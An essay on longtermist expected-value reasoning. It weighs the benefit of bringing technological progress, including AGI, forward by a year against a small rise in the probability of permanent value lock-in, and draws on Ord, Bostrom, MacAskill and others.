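# Modest technological acceleration and the risk of long-lasting value lock-in

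## The question and the terms it needs

Technological acceleration is any action that makes technological progress come sooner than it otherwise would. Value lock-in is an event that fixes the values of those who hold power, so that values outside a narrow set are very unlikely to replace them. Philosophers and economists who study the long-term future consider the two together because the technology that cures diseases and raises incomes might also give some government, company or alliance the means to make its values last. Most authors who take that possibility seriously expect the means to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.

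Suppose a government could adopt a policy that brings all technology forward by one year, including vaccines, cheap energy and AGI. The same policy would raise the probability of a permanent value lock-in by a small amount, say from 5 to 5.1 per cent (both figures are invented). What would have to be true for the policy to be worth adopting?

The usual tool for such a choice is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. A 1 per cent chance of winning £1,000 has an expected value of £10. Write B for the value of getting everything a year early, L for the value that a lock-in would destroy, and Δp for the rise in the probability of lock-in. The policy is then worth adopting when

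B > Δp × L

and the break-even probability, the rise in risk at which the year stops being worth having, is B divided by L. Someone who accepts expected value has little to object to in the inequality itself. The disagreements are about what to put into it.

Some people will reject expected value, or accept it as only part of the answer. They might think it wrong to impose even a tiny risk of permanent tyranny on people who never agreed to it, whatever the expected value. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord grants that such calculations cover only the part of morality that concerns value, and leave out personal freedoms and unbreakable rules.

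### What "a year earlier" means

Ord draws humanity's future as a curve v(t), the value of everything going on at time t. The area under the curve, from now (t = 0) to the end of civilisation (t = τ), is the value of the whole future. An *advancement* slides the curve to the left by a fixed time δt:

v*(t) = v(t + δt)

With δt at one year, the world of 2040 has the medicine and the wealth, and also the laws and moral norms, that would otherwise have belonged to 2041. (A real technology policy would probably leave the laws and norms some way behind, which matters later.) A *permanent speed-up* squeezes the curve instead:

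v*(t) = v(γt), with γ slightly above 1

If γ is 1.01, people achieve in 100 years what would have taken them 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010, so their lead keeps growing.

Ord suspects that many apparent speed-ups are really advancements. If a discovery was going to happen anyway, making it now only changes its date. Agriculture made human development much faster, but people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world, so each group of inventors at most brought it forward. Modest acceleration is therefore best understood as an advancement, unless there is reason to think the lead would widen. Ord guesses that gaining even one year might take something like the effort of everyone alive working for a year, and that realistic projects gain days.

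Both kinds of change move everything at once. Differential development instead means speeding up protective technologies and institutions relative to dangerous ones, for example by funding vaccines ahead of the techniques for making new pathogens. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, Ord insists on this distinction because a good argument for speeding up some parts of progress is not an argument for speeding up all of it, and may even count against speeding up the rest.

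### Whose welfare counts, and when

The sizes of B and L depend on whose lives they include. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, assumes that the value of a life of a given length and quality does not depend on when the person lives or whether they exist yet. On this impersonal view, future people count even if they exist only because of our choices. On a person-affecting view, the only effects that count are those on people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose.

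A woman of eighty who will live another decade if a treatment arrives a year early counts on both views. A child born in the year 5000 is a harder case, because almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, and after a few generations the population consists of different individuals. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that even helping a stranger across a road can have this effect. So a defender of the person-affecting view can say that the policy does not make the distant subjects of a locked-in regime worse off, because without it they would never have been born. L then shrinks to the harm lock-in does to people whose existence does not depend on the choice, while B still includes the benefit to the woman of eighty. The person-affecting view has several versions, and Greaves notes that it is unclear what they imply even about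 how bad extinction would be.

Time raises a separate difficulty. Economists commonly discount, which means giving later costs and benefits less weight than earlier ones. The standard formula for the discount rate, the Ramsey rule, has two parts:

r = ρ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer. Their product is a reason to discount future money, since a pound does less for a richer descendant. Ord accepts this, but it does not apply to his calculation, which adds up welfare. He rejects ρ, the rate of pure time preference, which discounts welfare merely because it comes later.

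Even a small ρ is enough to decide the question. At 1 per cent a year, welfare a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth as much as the same welfare today, and a constant level of welfare that lasted for ever would add up to only a hundred years' worth. A lock-in of ten million years would therefore be hardly any worse than one of a thousand years.

Most authors in this debate set ρ at zero because they hold that people matter equally whenever they live. Ord describes this as the consensus of moral philosophers and says the economists Pigou, Ramsey and Harrod agreed. He also cites experimental evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others, such as their children or future generations, even if they are impatient about their own lives. This evidence is weaker support, since people's preferences do not settle how they ought to weigh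 lives. *Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves 2017) surveys the large, separate literature on the right rate for public policy, mostly from the economists' side.

Rejecting ρ leaves two other reasons for discounting, and Ord handles both without a discount rate. The first is that civilisation may not be around to enjoy later benefits. He would include that risk in the probabilities of different futures. This works better here because a policy can itself change the risk, and a fixed discount rate would not reflect that change. The second is that undiscounted value over an infinite future can add up to infinity, and then comparisons between policies fail. Ord avoids this by allowing the future to be any finite length.

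Ord argues that getting good things a year early matters even to someone very patient. If life keeps improving, people at every later date have the quality of life that would otherwise have come a year later, so they get more of what is good as well as getting it sooner.

### Existential risk and lock-in

Bostrom counts a risk as existential if it could prematurely wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential to develop well. He divides such risks into four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. A lock-in of bad values fits best under flawed realisation, in which humanity develops nearly all the technology it could, but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. If the lock-in also stopped technology short of that point, it would be permanent stagnation.

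Many lock-ins would not be existential catastrophes. Ord suggests that an existential catastrophe must destroy at least about 90 per cent of the future's value. A lock-in that destroyed 30 per cent would fall well short of that, but its L could still be enormous.

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (Forethought, 2023; usually cited as 2022), gives the most careful definition of lock-in. A feature of the world locks in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and much less afterward because far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability. Human extinction would be a lock-in on this definition. So would the departure of many independent groups of space settlers in different directions, if worldwide coordination then became permanently impossible.

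*Global value lock-in* applies the same idea to values. Before the event, powerful actors might come to hold any of many different values. Afterwards, all their values fall within a much narrower range, and there is very little chance that anyone with power will later adopt values outside it. A permanent lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends. Finnveden and his co-authors also use the term for shorter lock-ins that last at least millions of years and make a substantial difference to the value of the future. Their example is a lock-in that lasts a billion years, until the civilisation meets aliens.

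The probabilities in these definitions are roughly what an observer would predict after watching millions of civilisations like ours. This observer is far better informed than we are but still cannot foresee the weather or the exact DNA of future people. Because the probabilities are not anyone's actual opinion, a lock-in could happen without anyone alive noticing.

The values also don't have to be bad. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention basic human rights as something people might want to secure for a very long time, and they think some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from taking hold later. Institutions could also resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. This complicates the policy example, because L is an average over the values that might win. The policy's effect on lock-in is harmful only if those values are worse, on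 average, than whatever would have emerged without a lock-in.

### Cannot change, or will not

Two imaginary countries each keep their constitution unchanged for ten thousand years. In the first, most citizens would like to change it, but the constitution forbids its own amendment and guards loyal to the text arrest anyone who tries. In the second, a simple majority can rewrite the constitution at any time, but generations of schooling have left nobody who wants to.

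The first constitution cannot be changed, while the second could be but will not. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change", which fits the first country and seems to leave out the second. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman decline to use that definition because it requires deciding who has which options, which is unclear when some agents exist precisely to resist certain changes. This problem already arises in the first country, where the citizens cannot change the constitution because the guards will not put down their weapons, though they could do so tomorrow.

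William MacAskill starts from the same difficulty in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). The word "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, but he thinks that in some of the central cases, people with power shape society in a certain way and never change their minds, although they could. He is also dissatisfied with defining lock-in as a state that very probably persists. A society could enter a permanent cycle of boom and bust in which no single arrangement persists, or an event could settle the general direction of history while leaving the details open. His example of the latter is whether the United States or China becomes dominant after the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The system of government might change a great deal afterwards, but which country became dominant could still matter to the distant future.

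MacAskill therefore prefers *persistent path-dependence*. An effect has this property if it could easily have gone otherwise and if, in expectation, it lasts for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime. He adds that it should make a predictable difference to the expected value of the future, since an effect whose direction nobody can foresee gives no guidance. He calls the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best available, but observes that it has no sharp threshold for "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" reduction, so lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence.

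This affects how to read "permanent" in the original choice. Greaves describes a world dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity goes extinct, with about a 1 per cent chance that someone overthrows it. If humanity's potential means the best future still possible, the takeover has hardly reduced it, because that future could still follow an overthrow. Greaves thinks this is the wrong result, and it is hard to disagree, because nearly all of the probability has moved from much better futures to much worse ones. She would measure the loss in expected value instead. By that measure, a lock-in with a small chance of escape can be almost as bad as one with none.

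Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that their definition does not distinguish a ruler who makes a first guess about values permanent from a society that has reflected for centuries and would still listen to a new argument, but is unlikely to hear one that changes its mind. The second country could fit either description, so whether its constitution has locked in is a separate question from whether that is a loss.

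### The three quantities in dispute

The value of a year's head start on progress, B, depends on whose lives count. Most of B comes from preventing illness and early death if only people alive now count, but if future people count too, it depends on how much larger or better civilisation will become. This second view goes back to a 2003 paper by Bostrom on what is lost by delaying technology.

The loss from a lock-in, L, is the value the future would have without it, multiplied by the loss fraction λ, the share of that value the lock-in would destroy. Both factors are contested. The loss fraction compares the lock-in with what would otherwise have happened, not with the best that could have happened. If a rival faction would have locked in equally bad values ten years later, λ is close to zero, however dreadful the regime.

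Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it should be expected to end up in one over a long enough time. In that case, a year's acceleration might change the date of a lock-in but barely change its probability. A pure advancement also brings laws and norms forward along with technology, so society is as well prepared for each dangerous technology as it would have been otherwise. Policies that speed up technology but not institutions are a more plausible worry. Even then, Δp could be positive or negative, since a year's delay could give a worse government time to catch up.

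## Expected-value arithmetic

The arithmetic goes back to *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), a short paper that begins with what looks like a case for haste. Bostrom estimates how many people could be living in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, if an advanced civilisation had already settled it. He assumes it contains about 10¹³ stars. He also assumes, based on published designs for star-powered computers, that each star could supply 10⁴² operations a second, while a human brain needs roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer. Each star could then support 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If lives last about a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer for each second.

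Readers who doubt that a simulated mind would be a person can use Bostrom's more cautious estimate, which assumes ten billion biological humans around each star. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people at a time, and the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives for each second that settlement is delayed. On either estimate, bringing settlement forward by even one second would add so many lives that hardly anything else a person could do would matter as much as hastening technology. He thinks this should matter not only to utilitarians but to anyone who counts each person's welfare in full, however many other people there are and whenever they live.

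He then turns the argument round, because the civilisation in question might never exist. By his reckoning, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He does not write out the step, but it is short. Suppose a settled supercluster would produce value at a steady rate for τ years. A delay of d years loses d/τ of the total, and a percentage point of risk is worth 1/100 of the total. The two balance when

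d = τ / 100

so a delay of 10 million years corresponds to a τ of a billion years. Bostrom's ground for a number that large is that galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades.

The number of lives per second cancels out, so the reversal holds whether the figure is 10²⁹ or 10¹³. A sceptic who finds both figures absurd still has to explain what is wrong with the duration. A percentage point of risk is worth 10,000 years of delay if civilisation lasts only a million years, and a century of delay if it lasts ten thousand, which is still longer than the delays Bostrom has in mind.

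For lock-in, though, the argument has a gap. Bostrom measures safety by the probability that settlement eventually happens. He assumes that the settlers' lives would be worth living, on the ground that a civilisation able to settle a supercluster would probably also be able to provide decent conditions. A regime with permanently bad values would have that ability and might not use it. It could settle every star on schedule. If the loss were drastic enough, the outcome would still count as an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, but the sum would then need the loss fraction λ as well as a probability. (Bostrom also says that people who count only those now alive would have to balance speed against safety.)

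### What a year's head start is worth

Bostrom's comparison treats the future as a block of constant value. Ord gets a more general answer from the curve v(t), in effect by dividing the area under it into three pieces. Piece A is the value of the next δt years, say the coming year. Piece B is the value from then until civilisation ends at τ. Piece C is the value the year after τ would have had if civilisation had continued.

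By default humanity gets A and B. If everything arrives a year early and the end date stays where it was, humanity skips A and gets C:

V = A + B

V* = B + C

V* − V = C − A

Over so short a time the curve hardly moves, so A is close to a rectangle of height v0, the present value per year, and width δt. C is close to a rectangle of height vτ, the value per year at the end. The advancement is therefore worth about

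(vτ − v0)δt

If the value of a year changes by less than 5 per cent annually, each rectangle is accurate to within 5 per cent for advancements of up to a year. If the present year has a value of 1 and the final year has a value of 10, getting everything a year early is worth 9 times as much as the present year.

τ does not appear in this result, even though the advancement makes life better at every date from now until the end. The gain at each date is only the improvement that would otherwise have come over the following year. Added up over all dates, these gains equal the total rise from 1 to 10, whether that rise takes a thousand years or a billion. A longer future raises the value of an advancement only if it ends at a higher level.

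The lead might also fade. If everyone would have caught up by some date e anyway, the advancement is worth (ve − v0)δt, where ve is the value of a year at that date. This value doesn't depend on what happens at the end of civilisation. Ord puts Bostrom's case in this category because settlement begins sooner but the stars still burn out at the same time.

So far the end date has stayed fixed. Suppose instead that civilisation ends because somebody discovers a technology that reliably destroys it. Moving all discoveries forward by a year moves that one forward too. Humanity skips A and never gets C, so the change in value is

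−A ≈ −v0δt

and the advancement does harm, provided that life at present is worth having. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that gets steadily better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

Economists call a fixed end date exogenous and one that moves with development endogenous. The death of the sun and an asteroid impact are exogenous endings. Ord counts nuclear war, premature exhaustion of resources and a slow accumulation of bureaucracy as endogenous. He thinks both kinds are plausible and does not try to say which is more likely. He complains that work on the value of progress rarely addresses this distinction, partly because economic models often assume an infinite future. In such a model there is always more of the curve to pull forward, which reminds Ord of a Ponzi scheme in which the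 debt never falls due.

The threat to the case for progress is smaller than it first appears. Let f be the probability that the end date is fixed. The expected value of an advancement is then

f(vτ − v0)δt − (1 − f)v0δt = (f × vτ − v0)δt

which is positive whenever f is greater than v0/vτ. Ord gives the example of final years ten times as good as present ones, where a 10 per cent chance of a fixed end is enough. If the last years were a million times as good, one chance in a million would do. He calls this a promising way to rescue the expected value of progress, although it makes the case for a faster year now depend on conditions at the very end of civilisation.

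Ord notes that the same reasoning applies to a permanent totalitarian regime, where the key question is whether progress changes when it begins. His formulas can be adapted to show the size of the effect. Suppose such a regime is certain to come and will last until a fixed end date, with each year under it worth vR. If a year's progress brings it a year closer, people lose a year at today's level and get an extra year under the regime, a change of (vR − v0)δt. This is a loss if life under the regime is worse than life today, but the loss is limited to about one year. Bringing forward an inevitable lock-in therefore matters much less than causing one that would never have happened.

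### Speed-ups and lasting improvements

A permanent speed-up needs a separate calculation because the lead grows. With γ at 1.01, humanity gets through its whole default future in about 99 per cent of the time. If the end date is fixed, the remaining 1 per cent is available for more life at roughly the final level. If the end date moves, that time disappears, and people pass through every stage of history with slightly less time to enjoy each. Writing v̄ for the average value of a year over the whole future, Ord obtains these results:

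| Change | Value if the end date is fixed | Value if the end date moves with progress |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement by δt | (vτ − v0)δt | −v0δt |
| Permanent speed-up by a factor γ | (vτ − v̄)(1 − 1/γ)τ | −v̄(1 − 1/γ)τ |
| Every year better by a factor k | (k − 1)v̄τ | (k − 1)v̄τ |

How much more a speed-up is worth than an advancement depends on the shape of the curve, although the τ in the speed-up formula makes it look far more powerful. If the value of a year climbs in a straight line from near zero for a thousand years and then stays level for a million, the final level is barely above the average, since nearly all years are at that level. Under Ord's formula, a 1 per cent speed-up is then worth about five years on the plateau, much the same as a five-year advancement, because there is nothing left to speed up once people reach the plateau.

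The bottom row of the table shows what Ord calls an enhancement, a permanent proportional improvement. Making every year 1 per cent better is worth 1 per cent of the value of the entire future, however long it lasts and whether or not progress changes when it ends. Ord finds that reducing near-term existential risk also increases the future's expected value proportionally. Raising the chance of survival from 80 to 81 per cent multiplies that value by 81/80, equivalent to making every year 1.25 per cent better.

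Many supposed enhancements fail to qualify for the same reason as many apparent speed-ups: somebody would have made the improvement later anyway. Ord thinks the likeliest exceptions involve lock-in. If the values that guide humanity are going to become fixed at some point, improving them beforehand could make a difference for as long as civilisation lasts. A lock-in of worse values works the same way in reverse, with k below 1. If it destroys half the value of every later year, k is 0.5 and the loss is half the future. In the notation of the original policy choice, the loss fraction λ is 1 − k, and

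L = λv̄τ

Such small probabilities matter because the loss from lock-in depends on τ, while the benefit of the advancement does not.

### The break-even probability

The break-even probability is B divided by L. Ord's chapter does not give a formula for it, but it follows from two that he does give. With a fixed end date,

B / L = (vτ − v0)δt / (λv̄τ)

Now suppose that the value of a year rises fairly quickly to a plateau far above today's level and stays there. The final value is then about equal to the average, and today's value is small enough to ignore. Those terms cancel, leaving

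break-even probability ≈ δt / (λτ)

If acceleration gains one year and lock-in loses half the future's value, δt is 1 and λ is 0.5. The break-even probability is then 2 in a million if civilisation would last a million years, or 2 in a billion if it would last a billion. Ord makes a similar comparison for existential risk as a whole. He finds that over a million-year future, a one-year advancement is about as important as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival, and he thinks the latter looks much more achievable.

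The policy in the original example brought progress forward by one year and raised the probability of lock-in from 5 to 5.1 per cent, an increase of 1 in 1,000. With half the value of a million-year future at stake, that is 500 times the break-even increase. The policy would break even if it brought progress forward by 500 years, or if civilisation were short-lived, with a τ of 2,000 years.

Nobody knows τ, and averaging over its possible values does not help the case for the policy much. On a plateau of a given height, the formula uses the mean of τ, which a small chance of a very long future can dominate. For example, a 99 per cent chance that civilisation will last ten thousand years and a 1 per cent chance that it will last a billion give a mean of about 10 million years. The break-even probability is then 2 in 10 million. If there is also only an even chance that progress leaves the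 end date fixed, the expected benefit of the advancement roughly halves, and so does the break-even probability.

No one can estimate the probability of a value lock-in to within 2 in a million, and for most policies it would be hard to estimate to within several percentage points. The formula therefore cannot be used to show that a given policy falls just below the limit. For anyone who accepts the assumptions, the main question is whether a policy raises or lowers lock-in risk, since almost any effect large enough to notice would outweigh a year of faster technological progress. A policy that slightly lowered the risk would be worth having even if it delayed technological progress by a year.

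### Whether value reaches a plateau

Of the assumptions behind the formula, the plateau has the greatest effect on the answer. Suppose instead that the value of a year grows at a constant rate g until the end. Getting a year ahead then makes every later year better by the proportion g, so, as Ord observes, the advancement behaves exactly like an enhancement. Its benefit is about gδt times the whole future, and the break-even probability becomes

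gδt / λ

With growth of 1 per cent a year and λ at 0.5, the break-even increase in lock-in risk is 2 percentage points, however long civilisation lasts, so the policy that was 500 times too risky is now easily worth adopting.

Ord doubts that the value of human life can grow exponentially for very long, and a simple calculation supports him. At 1 per cent a year, it would multiply by about 10⁴³ in ten thousand years. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) estimates that anyone starting from here could ever reach or affect between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Even if people could use all of them by then, each star would have to support at least 10²⁰ times as much value as all of humanity does today, though a signal sent now would by then have crossed only a small part of our own galaxy.

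A civilisation spreading through space might grow steadily for a long time without growing exponentially. The volume it can reach rises with the cube of time, so Ord suggests a cubic curve as one possibility. On that curve, the final year would be four times as valuable as the average year. The break-even probability for a million-year future would therefore rise from 2 to 8 in a million, which does little to support the policy. The answer changes much only if growth stays exponential or the curve ends in a very high and narrow peak.

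In *On progress and prosperity*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2014) responds to the argument that because progress has made life better in the past, more of it should make the long-run future better too. He accepts that progress has improved life, since better technology makes people better off at the time and helps them develop the next technology. But he expects this process to end long before civilisation does. He argues that our distant descendants will live in a world that has already developed nearly everything it can, so speeding up progress today does nothing to improve their quality of life.

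Christiano imagines replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. The people of the nineteenth century would have had much better lives, but afterwards the same events would have happened, a hundred years sooner. He values that gain, and thinks progress would be a dominant consideration if only the next hundred years mattered, or perhaps even the next five hundred. Over longer periods, he thinks it matters more whether people's ability to solve problems grows faster than their ability to create them.

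Ord replies that an advancement still has value if civilisation later reaches a plateau. If civilisation has spread to an enormous number of worlds, one more year at that level is worth a great deal, and Ord's chapter shows that the benefit grows with the height of the plateau but not with its length. He reads Christiano's argument as showing that reducing existential risk is even more important than advancing progress, not that progress has no long-run value or might do harm. He also thinks it uncertain whether humanity will survive long enough to reach a plateau.

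Ord and Christiano are closer than this exchange suggests. If humanity's end date is fixed, moving the nineteenth century's technology forward by a hundred years would also give humanity an extra hundred years at the far end, which Christiano's illustration leaves out. With a billion-year future, those hundred years are one ten-millionth of the whole. This is enormous compared with anything people achieve today, as Ord says, but negligible compared with a small change in where civilisation is heading, as Christiano says. A decision about lock-in depends on the second comparison.

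### When an advancement skips some of the danger

Ord's result for a moving end date assumes that civilisation will certainly pass through the coming year. A natural reply is that it might not. One way to allow for this is to treat progress as a Markov process, a random process in which what happens next depends only on the present state and not on how the process got there. Let q0 be today's level of development and q1 the level that would normally come a year later. Write S for the value people can expect before reaching q1, and P for the probability that they get there at all. If E(q) is the expected value of the future from level q, then

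E(q0) = S + P × E(q1)

Jumping straight to q1 changes the expected value by

E(q1) − E(q0) = (1 − P)E(q1) − S

If P is 1, only −S, the loss of the skipped year, remains, and Ord's result holds. It holds even if later events are highly random, because civilisation faces the same dangers from q1 onwards however it got there. But if there is some chance of catastrophe during the skipped year, the jump avoids that risk, and the advancement is beneficial when the risk, 1 − P, exceeds S/E(q1). For a million further years, each worth no more than the present one, that threshold is only about one in a million.

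Ord says that an advancement could have positive value even with a moving end date if it skips the risk in the next stretch of the trajectory. Whether it skips that risk depends on what produces the danger. Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which last as long as a dangerous condition does, from transition risks, which come with a particular change. Living with large nuclear arsenals is a state risk. If some later development would make them harmless, reaching it a year sooner means one year less of exposure. The first creation of a superintelligent AI is more like a transition risk, because people face it once and arriving a year earlier only changes when they face it.

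A state risk could be large enough to reverse the earlier conclusion about the policy. Suppose there were a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year until people reached some safer level of technology. If the policy brought that level forward by a year, it would save an expected one-thousandth of the future. It would also add a 1 in 1,000 risk of a lock-in that forfeits half the future, an expected loss of one two-thousandth. On these invented figures the policy is worth adopting, and the length of the future makes almost no difference because the expected gain and loss both scale with it.

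Natural disasters do not pose a risk that large. In his essay on advancing progress, Ord infers from the fossil record that natural extinction risk is below 1 in 1,000 per century, or about 1 in 100,000 per year. If advancing progress by one year also brought complete protection from these disasters a year closer, it could offset an added lock-in risk of up to 2 in 100,000. That is ten times the break-even probability for a million-year future, but one-fiftieth of the risk in the example. Ord adds that progress seems to be creating larger dangers than the natural ones it could remove.

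The Markov assumption becomes doubtful for man-made dangers, because it implies that a society that reached a given level of technology quickly is no worse off than one that got there slowly. If the faster society's laws and habits have not kept up with its technology, the two are not in the same state. The faster society might avoid a year of one danger but be less prepared for the next. The formula can include this effect only as a change in the probability of catastrophe after q1, which someone would have to estimate.

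### Galaxies out of reach

Delay causes a physical loss that can be calculated without a curve of value. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away, and each will eventually be too far for anything leaving here, even at the speed of light, to reach. Ord calculates that the region humanity could still affect contains about 20 billion galaxies and loses about three a year. The region's volume shrinks by one part in 5 billion per year.

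He gives these approximate losses for longer delays:

| Delay in setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| A million years | One in 5,000 |
| Ten million years | One in 500 |
| A hundred million years | One in 50 |
| A billion years | One in five |
| Ten billion years | Four in five |

After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain reachable. Slower spacecraft can reach fewer galaxies at the start, but the proportions hardly change for speeds between 2 and 100 per cent of the speed of light. These figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and Ord warns that the limits might not apply if that model is wrong.

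Losing three galaxies a year means losing thousands of stars every second. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) argues that the relative loss is what matters, though the absolute loss might seem to call for "a grand strategy of haste". Waiting a year is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by more than one part in 5 billion. Similarly, an advancement that saves one part in 5 billion of the future is offset by a 4 in 10 billion chance of a lock-in that destroys half of it. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 50 million years, the time it takes for the reachable volume to shrink by 1 per cent. Bostrom's figure of "over 10 million years" is reasonably close, although it is based on a different assumption, the lifespan of galaxies.

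Bostrom and Ord measure different losses. Bostrom's rate of loss counts unused starlight as permanently lost. Ord points out that stars radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light. If a future civilisation could extract a reasonable fraction of the energy in matter, for instance by dropping it into black holes, the starlight that escaped before it arrived would hardly matter, because most of the usable energy would remain. The main physical loss from waiting would then be the galaxies that had moved out of reach.

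## How the cause, size and duration of the loss change the answer

The break-even probability δt/(λτ) assumes that faster progress causes a lock-in that would not otherwise have happened, that the lock-in destroys a fixed share of the future's value, and that the loss lasts until civilisation ends. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. Acceleration might do harm without raising the probability of lock-in, or a lock-in might do so little damage that a year of progress is easily worth the risk.

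### Three routes from acceleration to harm

Suppose AGI would arrive in 2050 by default, and a policy brings it forward to 2049. People might then have too little time to agree on safeguards, and a lock-in might happen that the extra year would have prevented. The formula covers that case. Alternatively, a lock-in might be inevitable, and the policy might bring it forward to a year when people's values are worse. Or the policy might change who holds power when the lock-in comes.

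An earlier lock-in does not necessarily fix worse values. A pure advancement brings values forward along with technology, so if lock-in moves from 2050 to 2049, society fixes the same values. If civilisation still ends on the same date, the locked-in society lasts a year longer.

If only the technology arrives early, people in 2049 fix the values of 2049. Say that each further year of moral learning would improve the whole locked-in future by a fraction m, and write F for the value of that future if it starts in 2050 and continues at a steady level for τ years. Starting a year early adds about F/τ. Missing a year of learning costs mF. The net effect is

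F(1/τ − m)

and acceleration breaks even when

m = 1/τ

If the future lasts a million years and lock-in is certain, a year's acceleration breaks even when m, the improvement in the locked-in future from each extra year of moral progress, is one part in a million. If a century of moral progress would make that future only 1 per cent better, m is about 1 in 10,000, and a year's acceleration loses a hundred times what it gains, even though it makes lock-in no more likely. If the probability of lock-in is only 5 per cent, the break-even value of m is 20 times as large, but that is still only 2 parts in 100,000 per year.

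Anyone who expects values to get worse between now and 2050, perhaps because of a war, would make m negative and have a reason to prefer an earlier lock-in. If laws and norms keep up with half of the acceleration, the loss is half as large.

How far moral learning would lag behind technology depends partly on what AI turns out to be good at. In the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant warned that AI might be especially bad at philosophy and long-range strategy. Training needs either huge amounts of data or quick, easily obtained feedback, the participant argued, and these fields offer little of either. Such systems might even set philosophy back by persuading people of bad arguments. Another participant expected AI to speed up philosophy less than mathematics but more than most science, which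 has to wait for experiments. This participant also thought a pause in AI development might be ten times as useful once AI could help with the work people wanted to do during it. If so, m is small now and will be much larger later, and the harm from losing a year depends on which year is lost. Nobody in the exchange had measurements, so these are informed guesses.

Power can change hands without anyone's values changing. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, imagine a dictator who initially secures power for ten years, uses that time to find ways of holding on for another twenty, and is still in office when AGI arrives, after which nobody can remove him. In such a case, AGI arriving a year earlier or later could matter a great deal. If it came in 2049, it would benefit a ruler due to fall at the end of that year, but it might come too early for someone who would have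 seized power that December.

Let q be the probability that the policy changes who wins, and d the average fraction by which the new winner's future is worse than the old one's. The policy breaks even when qd = 1/τ. If the new winner's future would be 10 per cent worse, a 1 in 100,000 chance of the change cancels a year's gain over a million-year future. But d also averages over changes for the better, and it could easily be negative. Two rival governments could both cite this calculation as a reason to race, each convinced that it would use AGI more wisely than the other.

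MacAskill and Assadi distinguish actions that change when a lock-in happens from actions that improve what gets locked in. Their examples of changing the timing include clauses that make major treaties lapse unless governments renew them, and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. To improve a lock-in, they suggest spreading power among the institutions that will govern AGI and encouraging moral reflection beforehand. Delay helps with the first two routes if people use the time to learn or to agree on safeguards. It does much less to change who holds power, unless it happens to outlast a bad ruler.

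### How much of the future a lock-in would destroy

Bostrom's rule of thumb for anyone acting for the general good, which he calls Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Under this rule, a lock-in that destroyed 30 per cent of the future's value would not count against a policy, because it falls short of an existential catastrophe.

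MacAskill and Assadi think the rule can recommend the worse of two options. They imagine a future in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would cut that risk from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later date. To compare the options, they split the effect of an action x, relative to a baseline b, into two parts:

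EVx = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. With Kb set at 1, the world government adds 0.01 to expected value by making survival more likely and subtracts 0.05 by making the surviving future worse. The net result is a loss of 0.04, but under maxipok only the 0.01 gain matters.

The rule would still be safe if mild losses of this kind hardly ever occurred. It would be safe under an assumption that MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, which says that whatever we do, the future will be either close to worthless or close to some very high value, with little probability in between. The loss fraction λ could then only be near 0 or near 1.

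Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might deliberately avoid hearing the arguments. A defender of Bostrom's view can answer that selfish wants are soon satisfied, so in a very rich future even a weak wish to do good would direct most spending. But some selfish wants have no limit, such as the wish to be richer than everyone else, and people who do spend their fortunes on moral causes may choose the wrong ones, such as the endless temples to a favoured god that MacAskill and Assadi mention.

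Dichotomy might also be true if value has a ceiling that is easy to reach. A future in which a hundred billion people live free and very happy lives, with nature restored and hardly any suffering, sounds close to the best possible. Few of us would swap it for a 0.1 per cent chance of something better and a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction. But badness doesn't seem to have a matching floor. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, so the value of futures could still vary widely below zero. This affects λ, which is above 1 for any lock-in that leaves the future worse than nothing.

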